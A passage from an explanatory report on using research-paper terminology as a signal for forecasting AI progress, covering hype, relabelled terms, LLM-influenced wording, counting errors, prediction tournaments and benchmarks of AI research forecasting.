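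The decline may have been gentler than these counts suggest. The 2023 papers in the sample averaged 35 citations, which is high for such recent work. The search therefore seems to have favoured well-cited papers, and newer papers have had less time to collect citations. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) found that the total number of capsule papers had levelled off, while the number at leading conferences was still rising.

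Part of the trouble with capsule networks was technical. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) reports that in networks with several capsule layers, many capsules "died", meaning they stopped responding to any input. In the best network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer were dead. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) found the same pattern in three other designs on five image collections. As the networks got deeper, more capsules died and accuracy fell.

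Capsule networks were also poorly suited to the common software and chips, which engineers had tuned for standard designs. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of a convolutional network, but still ran much more slowly. Unlike convolutional networks, capsule networks also had no pretrained models that anyone could adapt. The number of papers in 2019 was therefore an accurate measure of interest in capsule networks, but not of whether they would work on larger problems.

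Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are a more recent and less clear-cut case. An ordinary neural network learns the strength of each connection and applies a fixed curve at each neuron. A KAN, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in April 2024, learns a separate curve for every connection. Researchers soon produced many variants. That July, Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. According to *Bridging KAN and MLP* (2025), the KANs had lower error on seven of eight mathematical formulas but did much worse on image tests. When Yu and colleagues gave the ordinary networks the same kind of learnable curves, they often matched or beat the KANs on the formulas. The KANs' advantage on the formulas seems to have come from the curves, not the new architecture.

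Later evidence is divided. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews published results and concludes that KANs tend to match or beat ordinary networks, especially when they use curves suited to the problem. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found ordinary networks slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites tests on scientific problems in which the original KANs were both less accurate and less efficient. The term was exciting because KANs might replace ordinary networks, but they have found a niche instead.

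Most new labels are rarely reused. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that 88 to 89 percent of acronyms in machine learning papers appeared fewer than ten times, compared with 79 percent across science. The newest acronyms have had little time to spread, so the final share is probably a little lower.

Topics that do become popular can fade quickly. In Du and Huang's data on trending papers, the median topic took eight months to reach its largest share and one more month to fall to half of it. The one-month figure probably exaggerates how quickly topics fade. A topic needed only 15 papers in total to qualify, so its peak month might have had three papers and the next month one, just by chance.

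A falling share is also a poor sign that a method has failed. Du and Huang sorted topics into the stages of the "hype cycle", a scheme from the consultancy Gartner in which expectations soar, collapse and partly recover. Their rule put large language models and diffusion models in the "trough of disillusionment" because their shares had fallen, even though the number of papers on both was still growing. Similarly, CVPR papers on neural radiance fields declined after peaking at 31 in 2023, but researchers had not lost interest in 3D scenes, as papers on Gaussian splatting, a newer way of representing them, grew to about 38 in 2025.

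Forecasters can best guard against hype by waiting for an independent comparison that gives the new method and the old one the same resources. For KANs this took about three months, which was soon enough to be useful. For capsule networks, the studies explaining why they did not scale came about six years after the announcement, too late to help.

### Promotional language

Authors also promote their own work more than they used to. Rangarajan and Krishnan counted sensational words, such as those for novelty or importance, in NeurIPS abstracts, and found that the rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The rate rose more slowly in arXiv papers outside machine learning, and the gap widened after 2022. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) tracked 139 promotional words across 17 million papers. Use of these words rose steadily in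 all 23 fields studied, and the rise sped up from 2023.

Word counts like these cannot separate exaggeration from description. The list Cunningham and colleagues used includes "robust", "efficient" and "first". In machine learning, "robust" often means a system keeps working when someone tampers with its input, so a sober paper on that subject would score as hype. A strong result may also justify a bold claim.

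Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate the writing from the results. They took 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper, leaving out the authors' commentary.
2. The model wrote 30 new abstracts from that material, each in the voice of a different character, from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to Geoffrey Hinton.
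3. A second model compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one that made stronger claims.
4. A statistical formula turned the results into a single score for the real abstract.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every abstract a strength π:

probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If a real abstract has a strength of 3 and a character's version has a strength of 1, the judge should pick the real one 75 percent of the time. The final score is the logarithm of the strength. All 31 abstracts describe the same results, so a high score means the wording is bolder than the material required.

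According to *Measuring AI Hype*, from the University of Michigan's data science institute (MIDAS), Qiu first tried asking a language model to rate overstatement on a ten-point scale, but it gave nearly every paper a two or a three. The comparison method agreed with the majority of human judges on 88 percent of 69 pairs of abstracts.

The scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. The NeurIPS word counts had been rising since 2015, so some of their earlier growth may have reflected real results or changing vocabulary, though the two studies cover different conferences. A score one point higher went with about 24 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more posts on Twitter. A reviewer rating one point higher went with about 89 more citations. The scores had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (−0.015).

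Qiu and colleagues controlled for reviewers' ratings, subject and year, but not for the authors' fame. Well-known laboratories may write more boldly and attract more citations whatever they write, so the wording may explain less of the difference in citations than it seems to.

Promotional adjectives like "groundbreaking" can appear in a paper about anything, so a forecaster can delete most of them from the list of candidate terms and lose almost no information, apart from a few like "robust" that have a technical meaning. A hype term like "capsule network" names a method, and its count rises when people take up that method, even if they write about it modestly. Nobody can make a similar list of hype terms to delete, because they look like any other new term until the work falls short of expectations.

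Enthusiastic writing misleads forecasters more when they use citations or online attention to decide which terms to watch, because both measures depend partly on the writing. Reviewers' ratings are a useful check, but few conferences publish them, and they arrive months after the preprint. Qiu and colleagues' method works on any paper with full text, but it needs 30 rewritten abstracts and 30 comparisons for each paper. They found that 15 characters gave nearly the same ranking.

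A forecaster should not rely only on a language model to judge the writing. Rangarajan and Krishnan had six models rate the readability of NeurIPS abstracts, and the ratings rose after 2022. All 15 standard readability formulas showed readability falling, which suggests that the models gave higher ratings to the polished style that language models produce.

### Relabelling and changing meanings

A new name can make an old subject look new. Khanbayov and Kurban note that "pre-trained language models" peaked as a topic at ACL in 2021, after which authors switched to "large language models". A program that tracks the labels separately would record one topic declining and a new one appearing. At ACL, papers with the new label rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, nearly 90-fold. Across all five conferences, papers with any key phrase containing "language model" rose about 11-fold over the same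 period. Most of the growth was therefore real, but the new label made it look several times faster.

Counting all the names for a subject together solves this problem when the old and new names share a word. When they don't, someone has to know the old name. A forecaster can also compare references, since papers that relabel an old subject tend to cite the same earlier work as papers under the old name. This takes more work and fails when authors don't cite their predecessors.

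The same term can also come to refer to different things over time. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) studied 7,650 papers from ten language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2023. The share of papers mentioning "language model" rose from 35 percent to 84 percent, but the models the term referred to kept changing.

Zhu and Rzeszotarski also checked whether authors were using the term more heavily. In 2020 the average paper, including those that never mentioned language models, used the term 4.29 times. If only the share of papers mentioning it had grown, the average at the last conference in 2023 would have been about 10, but it was about 27. Although papers used the general term more, they did not name a larger number of specific models, and at some conferences in 2022 and 2023 they named fewer.

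Zhu and Rzeszotarski tracked what the term referred to by having a language model extract names from titles and abstracts, then checking the candidates by hand. They found 103 models under 155 names. A forecaster could do the same for "agent" or "world model", but would have to update the list with every new release.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that words such as "reasoning", "hallucination" and "introspection" have both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one, so researchers and companies can benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting". One of their examples is the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, whose title says that the method "elicits reasoning", although the paper leaves open whether the model is "actually" reasoning.

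Relabelling in the field goes back to the term "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy coined it in 1955, partly to attract money for a summer workshop and partly to distinguish his approach from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Researchers were already working on logic-based programs and artificial neurons, so a forecaster who dated the field from its name would have missed this earlier work.

LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to describe the predictable effect of ambiguous words and the incentives to use them, not necessarily an intent to deceive. They support the argument with examples but do not measure how common the practice is, or whether ambiguous terms attract more money than precise ones. Still, an everyday word can mislead forecasters by suggesting a capability that nobody has shown. For example, a rise in papers on "introspection" in language models may only mean that more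 researchers are testing whether a model can predict its own outputs better than another model can.

Loose terms can also help a young field to form. LaCroix and colleagues accept that people with a shared background can use a familiar word to explore an unfamiliar subject. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer went further in 1989, describing ideas loose enough for different groups to use in their own ways but stable enough to let those groups work together. "Agent" arguably does this for researchers in reinforcement learning, software engineering and language modelling. A strict definition in 2023 might have kept some of them from working together.

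However, Cheng and colleagues found that scientific ideas spread further when they kept a consistent meaning. Both could be true if a loose meaning helps an idea spread at first and a precise one helps later. For a forecaster, an ambiguous term is reasonable evidence that people are taking up a subject, but poor evidence of what they have achieved. Reading a sample of papers and sorting them by meaning, as Chen and colleagues did for "recursive self-improvement", resolves most of the ambiguity but takes many hours per term.

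### Machine-assisted writing

Since ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, some words have spread because language models use them often. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured the effect in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They compared each word's actual frequency with a projection from the years before language models were common.

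Suppose a word appeared in 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1 percent in 2022. At that pace, it should have appeared in 1.3 percent in 2024. If it actually appeared in 5.3 percent, something new accounts for the word in at least 4 percent of abstracts. The share of machine-assisted abstracts must be higher, since many won't contain that word. Using groups of such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts, and up to 40 percent in some subsets.

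The change in vocabulary in 2024 was larger than the one during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the pandemic changed what researchers studied and the newer change was mostly one of style. This is a problem for forecasters because the calculation treats both changes the same way, so a person still has to separate them.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied a related method to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and found signs of LLM assistance in 89 percent of them by the end of 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.5 percent, because a full paper has many more sentences in which a language model could leave a trace.

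Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, asked which changes lasted. They studied 638,937 preprints up to April 2026, in four groups: AI, quantitative biology and statistics from arXiv, and medicine from medRxiv. Their method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend that can bend at a chosen date:

y = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·I + β₃·T

Here y is a word's average rate in a given month, t is the number of the month, I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T counts the months since. β₁ is the slope before November 2022, β₂ is any sudden jump at that date, and β₃ is the change in slope. If a word's rate rose by 0.01 a month before the date and by 0.05 a month after it, the slope changed by 0.04 a month, or 0.48 a year. To compare words, Hubarava and Ineichen divided the yearly change in slope by the standard deviation of the word's rate before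 November 2022. If that standard deviation were 0.1, the result in this example would be 4.8.

| Word | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | 6.10 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.10 |
| align | 3.14 | 1.51 | 1.92 | 2.71 |
| exhibit | 2.19 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| thus | −1.69 | −0.68 | −0.78 | −0.64 |

"Across" was still rising in every field in 2026. "Delve", the best-known sign of machine writing, rose sharply and then fell back, perhaps because authors learned to delete it or because newer models use it less. Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute any single change to language models, because their method shows only that the trend changed at about that time.

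A forecaster can test a word by comparing its growth in AI with its growth in other fields. If it rises as much in medicine as in AI, the cause is probably style, but if it rises only in AI, it is more likely to name a subject. The test is harder to apply to "align". AI researchers use the word for training models to follow human intentions, which may be why it rose most in AI. But it rose nearly as much in medicine, where that meaning is rare, so much of the increase must be style. Excluding the word would therefore miss some real alignment research, while including it would overstate the growth. A fixed list of style words also goes out of date, as happened with "delve".

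Language models could also distort the use of technical terms. If many authors ask the same model to polish an abstract, it may suggest the same fashionable label to all of them. Two groups that share a term would then look like independent adopters, even though both got it from the model. None of these studies measured that effect.

### Faulty counts

Faulty data can make a term appear to be rising when it isn't. Gracia used a service that links the words in PubMed records to standard concepts, and it treated the acronym "SOF" as sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that US regulators approved in December 2013. In reproductive biology, SOF has meant synthetic oviductal fluid, a liquid for growing embryos, since the 1970s. Gracia's program dated the drug's rise to July 2011, but 26 of the 34 records linked to the drug that month were false matches.

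The other eight were about the drug but used its code name, PSI-7977, because it did not yet have its final name. A search for "sofosbuvir" would have found nothing, and a search for "SOF" would have found mostly embryo research.

Gracia checked all 448 million links in the service and confirmed 52 cases of this kind, covering about 2.4 million faulty entries. Perhaps 800 more cases remain unconfirmed. Machine learning is at least as vulnerable, because its researchers coin so many acronyms. "RSI" meant repetitive strain injury in medicine long before it meant recursive self-improvement, and "RAG" refers to a pair of genes in immunology as well as retrieval-augmented generation. Terms made of whole words can be ambiguous too. When Ridho and colleagues searched for "capsule network" with a mapping tool, one cluster of results was about the lens capsule of the human eye.

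Careless text matching also inflates counts. An early version of Gracia's software looked for "uk" to find British authors, and it matched Duke, Milwaukee and leukemia. Nearly a third of the records it marked as British were false matches. A program that searched for "rag" in the same way would also match "storage" and "paragraph".

The simplest check for a second meaning is to read the oldest records a search returns. If a search for a method from 2020 finds papers from 1985, the term has another meaning. This takes a few minutes per term, but it cannot catch a second meaning that is just as recent. Searching for the full phrase instead of the acronym is safer, though it misses papers that use only the acronym.

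Labels that a database adds later cause a different error. PubMed's indexers use an official list of subject headings and sometimes apply a new heading to old articles. Gracia found a heading created in 2019 on articles from 2006, so dating the topic by its first labelled article would put it 13 years too early. Another heading had 1,411 records on the day it was created, which would look like a large topic appearing suddenly. Headings can also lag behind the research. For five topics whose dates Gracia has made public, the heading arrived between one and about seven years after the program detected the rise.

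These labels can also spoil a hold-out test. A researcher who downloads today's database to reconstruct 2015 will get labels that indexers assigned with later knowledge, so the method will appear to forecast further ahead than it could have. PubMed also switched from human to automated indexing around 2022, so a jump in a heading's use around then may reflect only the new procedure.

Splitting one subject among several names makes it look smaller than it is. In 2025 the label "large language models" covered about 1,296 papers at the five AI conferences, but 3,720 had some key phrase containing "language model". For reinforcement learning, the main label covered about 595 papers and the whole family of labels about 1,202. Splitting also distorts growth. Between 2024 and 2025, "agent" grew 4.3-fold, "agents" 8.3-fold and "LLM agents" 11-fold, although all three largely describe the same work.

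Merging names fixes this but introduces other errors. Du and Huang use a language model to combine hundreds of labels into about 20 groups each month. They cite "Multimodal LLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" as two labels that the model merges, yet both appear separately among their five largest topics. If the model merges two labels in March and separates them in April, one topic will seem to vanish for a month and then return. Some of the abrupt declines in their data may come from this inconsistency. A fixed table of synonyms would avoid it, but someone would have to maintain the table, and it would lag behind new terms.

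Counts for recent months are also incomplete. Three months after the end of June 2025, PubMed had 97.9 percent of the records it now has for that month, so a steady topic would have seemed to dip slightly. Databases revise old records as well. To measure the effect, Gracia reran the detector for June 2025 with PubMed's updates up to October 2026. It picked the same 20 topics, but eight changed rank. Gracia now plans to keep a dated copy of the database for each prediction, which for PubMed means storing about 40 million records each time.

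## What the signal adds to an AI forecast

Even an accurate count helps a forecaster only if it improves their forecast. Nobody seems to have measured that improvement for AI. The closest thing to a test is a tournament in which forecasters predicted both paper counts and benchmark scores.

### Paper counts and benchmark scores in a tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Some questions asked about benchmark records, computing hardware or economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Others asked how many papers in a named machine learning subfield would appear on arXiv before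 a given date.

To test for bias, Prieto looked at where each true answer fell within the forecast. If forecasters gave a 30 percent chance to 700 papers or fewer, and 700 appeared, the answer falls at 0.3. If forecasters are unbiased, the true answers to many questions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The answers to all 69 questions were, but the results differed by category. Forecasters overestimated the number of papers and the amount of computing power, and underestimated benchmark scores. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, by an amount that chance could explain.

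This is a problem for anyone who uses paper counts to gauge progress. In 2021 or 2022, they would have seen counts fall short of expectations and might have lowered their benchmark forecasts, which were already too low. But Prieto compared whole categories of question and did not check whether the subfields with unexpectedly many papers also had unexpectedly high scores, so the result is only weak evidence against the capability claim.

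Prieto had doubts about it too. Over about six months, the number of new preprints may depend more on conference dates than on how fast a subfield is growing. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they miss most of the surge in language-model papers that followed. The forecasts were not very good overall. They averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, on a scale where zero is the score for treating every value in the range as equally likely.

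### A count that changed its meaning

One of the tournament's subfields was few-shot learning, which aims to teach a system a new task from a handful of examples. Metaculus (2020) asked how many papers on it would appear on arXiv in the six months from 14 December 2020. The median forecast was 749 and the actual count was 744. This was an excellent forecast, though it helped that forecasters could still change their predictions two months into the period.

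Metaculus also asked for the total from January 2020 to the end of 2026, a question that will resolve soon. The early-2021 pace would give about 10,400 papers over the seven years. By autumn 2024 the median Metaculus forecast was 19,180, and forecasters gave a 47 percent chance that the total would exceed 20,000, the top of the question's scale. The last estimate before forecasting closed in February 2025 was above 20,000.

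In 2020, "few-shot learning" mostly meant a kind of experiment that IEEE's *Few shot learning* describes. Researchers give a system a few labelled examples of each of several new classes, often images, and test whether it can classify further examples. The test classes never appear in training, so that systems can't succeed by memorising. Researchers often trained their systems on many small tasks of this kind. Later work found that an ordinary classifier with a simple matching step at the end matched or beat many of those specialised methods.

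"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3, gave the phrase a second meaning. In this sense, the examples are a few solved problems in the prompt, and the model gets no further training. Researchers often evaluate language models this way, so a search for "few-shot" can now find papers on almost any subject. The total could pass 20,000 even if hardly anyone still worked on the original problem.

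The tournament also had a benchmark question on the accuracy that the best few-shot learning system would reach by 14 December 2026 on miniImageNet, an image test, after seeing one example of each new class. The median forecast on Metaculus was 91 percent. The question kept the term's original meaning, since it excludes models trained on extra data, which rules out most large pretrained models. If accuracy is near 91 percent and the paper count is above 20,000, the subfield's effort and results will appear to have grown together, even though many of the papers had nothing to do with the test.

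Other questions will have the same problem. One is about how many papers on multi-modal learning, which combines text, images and other kinds of data, will appear between February 2021 and February 2031. The middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus ranges from 5,000 to 15,300. Some of that range must come from uncertainty about what "multi-modal" will cover by 2031, now that most leading models handle images as well as text.

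### What AI forecasters rely on now

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that RAND published in April, describes the main ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

| Method | Recent findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
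| Computing power | Training of leading models has used four to six times as much each year since 2010 | More computing power does not guarantee more capability |
| Benchmark trends | Scores on MMLU, an exam-style test, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024 | Tests soon become too easy, and their questions leak into training data |
| Length of tasks | Doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | A trend cannot foresee a sudden break |
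| Expert surveys | Median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys | Different wording moved the median by 69 years |
| Crowd forecasts | Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 | A question that can be settled needs a narrower definition of AGI |

The review also rates how robust the signals are. Computing trends, investment and the general shift toward earlier dates rate highly, while forecasts of a specific year rate poorly. None of the signals comes from the words researchers use.

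Most methods in the table have an advantage over text because they track the quantity of interest or something close to it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. A forecaster who counted papers on computer chess would also have needed to know how the number of papers relates to playing strength.

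Text signals could still have a supporting role. The experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2020 gave their highest importance score, 4.52 out of 5, to forecasting methods that combine statistics with human judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that publication data, adjusted by experts, could probably help generate plausible scenarios, though they expected this to be difficult. Sarma and colleagues recommend following many imperfect indicators, and updating them often, during periods of rapid progress. Paper counts would suit this approach because arXiv adds new papers almost every day.

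A few forecasters have tried using this signal. In *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, BellardiaLemonus counted research terms on Google Scholar, arXiv, two online forums and other sources. BellardiaLemonus called this a "first-pass search" and used the counts to describe research trends.

### Can AI read the literature forward?

A program that learned from the whole literature might predict more than a count of single terms can. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) builds a network of more than 64,000 AI concepts from over 100,000 papers. Two concepts are linked if they have appeared together in a paper, and the task is to predict which unlinked pairs will appear together later. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022) describes an entry in a competition based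 on this network, which covered the literature from 1994 to 2017.

The most successful entries used network features that people had chosen by hand, typically ones such as the number of neighbours that two concepts share. If "transformer" and "protein" both have links to "sequence" and "attention", researchers are more likely to combine them. Krenn and colleagues were surprised that these methods beat systems that learned everything from the data. Like Augur, the approach looks for existing areas that researchers are about to combine, and it cannot produce a name for something that has none yet.

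*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a wider range of tests, using about 98,000 AI papers posted to arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. A system can learn from the first year and is tested on the second. Author records and citation counts exclude later information, so the system sees only what existed at the time.

| Task | Measure | Comparison method | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
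| Write a future paper's title and abstract from its main references | Similarity, 1 to 10 | 4.31 | 5.86 |
| Predict the first author's co-authors | Ranking, 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Predict which earlier work a team will build on | Ranking, 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Predict which older papers others will cite alongside a new one | Ranking, 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Predict citations in the first year | Average error | 4.67 | 4.31 |
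| Predict the change in each topic's share | Variation explained | 15 percent | 17 percent |
| Predict the change in share for pairs of topics | Variation explained | 19 percent | 19 percent |

The ranking score is higher when the right answers are nearer the top of the list. In the first task, the comparison method picked one of the paper's own references at random. The best system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that could search the earlier literature, scored only about a point and a half higher. It also knew which papers the future authors would draw on, which no real forecaster would know.

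The topic tasks come closest to testing the direction claim. A program sorted papers into 202 topics, and each method predicted how much a topic's share would change from year to year. Extending the past trend in a straight line explained 15 percent of the variation. The best method explained 17 percent. It used the h-index, a measure of an author's publications and citations, to look for topics that were attracting established researchers. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on these tasks and expect that more elaborate ones could do better.

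Another method added up each topic's recent citations. Its predictions had the highest correlation with the actual changes, 0.61, but they estimated the size of those changes less accurately than predicting the average change for every topic would have. For example, if three topics gain 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points and a method predicts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect, but the sum of squared errors is 28 times what it would be if the method predicted the average gain for all three. A forecaster could use such a method to rank topics but not to say how far each would rise.

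Ajith and colleagues also used the models to simulate a full year of new papers, adding each day's invented papers to the literature the system drew on. The invented papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period and grew more similar to one another as the year went on. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to spot new ideas this way.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a system's judgement about research with 500 tasks on language-model agents, language-model fine-tuning, retrieval and image generation. In some tasks, the system predicts which of several directions will gain momentum. In others, it finds a bottleneck, ranks research plans or chooses a conference for a project. The system sees only papers from before a cut-off date, in most cases 30 September 2025, and *ForeSci* marks its answers against later papers.

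They tested each of four language models alone, with a search tool, and inside three research agents. The table compares each model alone with the best of its three agents, which slightly favors the agents.

| Model | Match with later research, alone | Best agent | Persuasiveness, alone | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.591 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.619 | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.748 |
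| GLM-4.6 | 0.586 | 0.657 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.627 | 0.637 | 0.601 | 0.646 |

For three of the four models, the agents raised persuasiveness at least twice as much as the match with later research. The persuasiveness score comes from a program trained on human ratings, so readers would probably find the agents' forecasts more convincing than their accuracy justified. In one planning task, an agent supported its answer well with earlier papers but ranked the evaluation of robots and other physical systems last because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first because the lack of good evaluation was the main bottleneck.

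Tian and colleagues found many cases in which an agent cited relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When they made the agents check the step from evidence to decision, the match with later research rose by 0.028. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 analyses of forecasting on general questions, estimates that good software around a model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

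### A monitoring procedure

Researchers could test text signals properly with public data. The procedure below includes the precautions that earlier tests lacked.

1. **Fix the vocabulary.** List the candidate terms on a set date and merge each with its synonyms. NLP-KG's *Few-shot Learning* page, for example, groups "few shot", "few-shot" and "FSL". Write down which papers should count, such as those that teach a system new classes from a few labelled examples. Read a sample every few months to check that the term still means the same thing.
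2. **Count shares.** Use each term's share of the papers in the same categories and month, and keep a dated copy of the data.
3. **Work out what chance would achieve.** Apply the flagging rule to the whole list, then calculate how many successes the same number of random picks would produce. With a base rate of 13.5 percent, 20 random picks would average 2.7 successes and would reach six or more about 4 percent of the time. A method with 27 percent precision would average 5.4, so one list of 20 could easily fail to distinguish it from luck.
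4. **State the capability measure in advance.** For each flagged term, name a test, a score and a date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend targets that are well defined, can be judged unambiguously, will probably resolve soon and are useful to decision-makers. Scores tend to rise anyway, so count only a gain that beats the existing trend.
5. **Seal the list.** Publish a time-stamped fingerprint of the terms, measures and rules, as Gracia did for biomedical topics.
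6. **Score it.** Report growth, research direction and capability separately. Also score a forecast that uses only the capability trend, since the text signal is worth having only if it improves on that.
7. **Publish the misses.** Include the flagged terms that came to nothing and the capability gains that no flagged term preceded, so that others can calculate precision and recall.

Most of the work is in the first and fourth steps, because people have to read papers and choose a sensible test for each term. The counting takes little effort. A group could reduce its workload by following 50 terms instead of thousands, but it would then need several years of lists to collect enough results.

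### How much a flag should move a forecast

"World models", AI models that predict how a scene will change after an action, met Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria on 2025 data. They could help robots plan, so a forecaster might ask whether the best system on a particular robotics test will score at least ten points above the test's past trend by the end of 2027. The test's history might suggest a 20 percent chance.

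Multiplying the odds by the conference test's likelihood ratio of 2.35 would raise this to 37 percent. But that ratio measures how well a flag predicts growth in papers, and the forecaster wants to know about robots. Nobody has measured the ratio for capability gains, so the forecaster has to make assumptions. Suppose that half of the topics connected with a capability gain also explode in papers, compared with 12 percent of other topics, and that a flag is informative about the gain only because it predicts the explosion. The conference criteria flagged 63.3 percent of topics that exploded and 26.9 percent of those that did not, so

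chance of a flag if there is a gain = 0.5 × 0.633 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.451

chance of a flag if there is no gain = 0.12 × 0.633 + 0.88 × 0.269 = 0.313

likelihood ratio = 0.451 / 0.313 = 1.44

The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.36, and the probability from 20 to about 26.5 percent. If the term had not met the criteria, the probability would have fallen to about 17 percent.

A forecaster could easily count the same evidence more than once. If "world model", "video world model" and "world foundation model" all met the criteria, multiplying by 1.44 three times would raise the probability to 43 percent. But the three terms would share many authors and papers, so together they would provide little more evidence than one flag.

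Checking the adjustment would also take a long time. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 26.5 percent from one of 20 percent would require about 300 flagged terms, each with its own resolved capability test. Until someone collects that data, a forecaster who moves from 20 to 26.5 percent is relying mostly on the assumed 50 and 12 percent.

### Uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of the signal is choosing what to read. A flagged topic is about twice as likely to grow as one picked at random, and a false alarm takes only the time needed to read a few papers, so the list is worthwhile. It should not be the only source, because it will miss many topics, especially the newest.

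A flagged term can also prompt a forecaster to ask whether anyone has compared the new method with the old one on the same budget, whether the term's meaning changed while its count rose, as with "few-shot", and whether any test measures the ability the term refers to. For a term like "world model", the last question might lead the forecaster to commission a test before one is needed. These questions are useful even if the term predicts nothing, because the answers come from reading papers and running experiments.

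The evidence does not support using a term to date a capability, because most well-known terms came into wide use after the gains they are associated with. A forecaster should not move an AGI date earlier or later because a phrase has gained or lost popularity.

Governments also should not make a policy take effect automatically when use of a term surges. Sarma and colleagues advise caution about automatic triggers even for measured capabilities, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when systems cross them. They suggest reassessing plans when, for example, AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI automates more than half of AI research. They think AI companies are best placed to measure how much of the research is automated, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less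 reliable. The rise of the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2026 was one such indirect sign, and a good reason to ask the companies for the figure.
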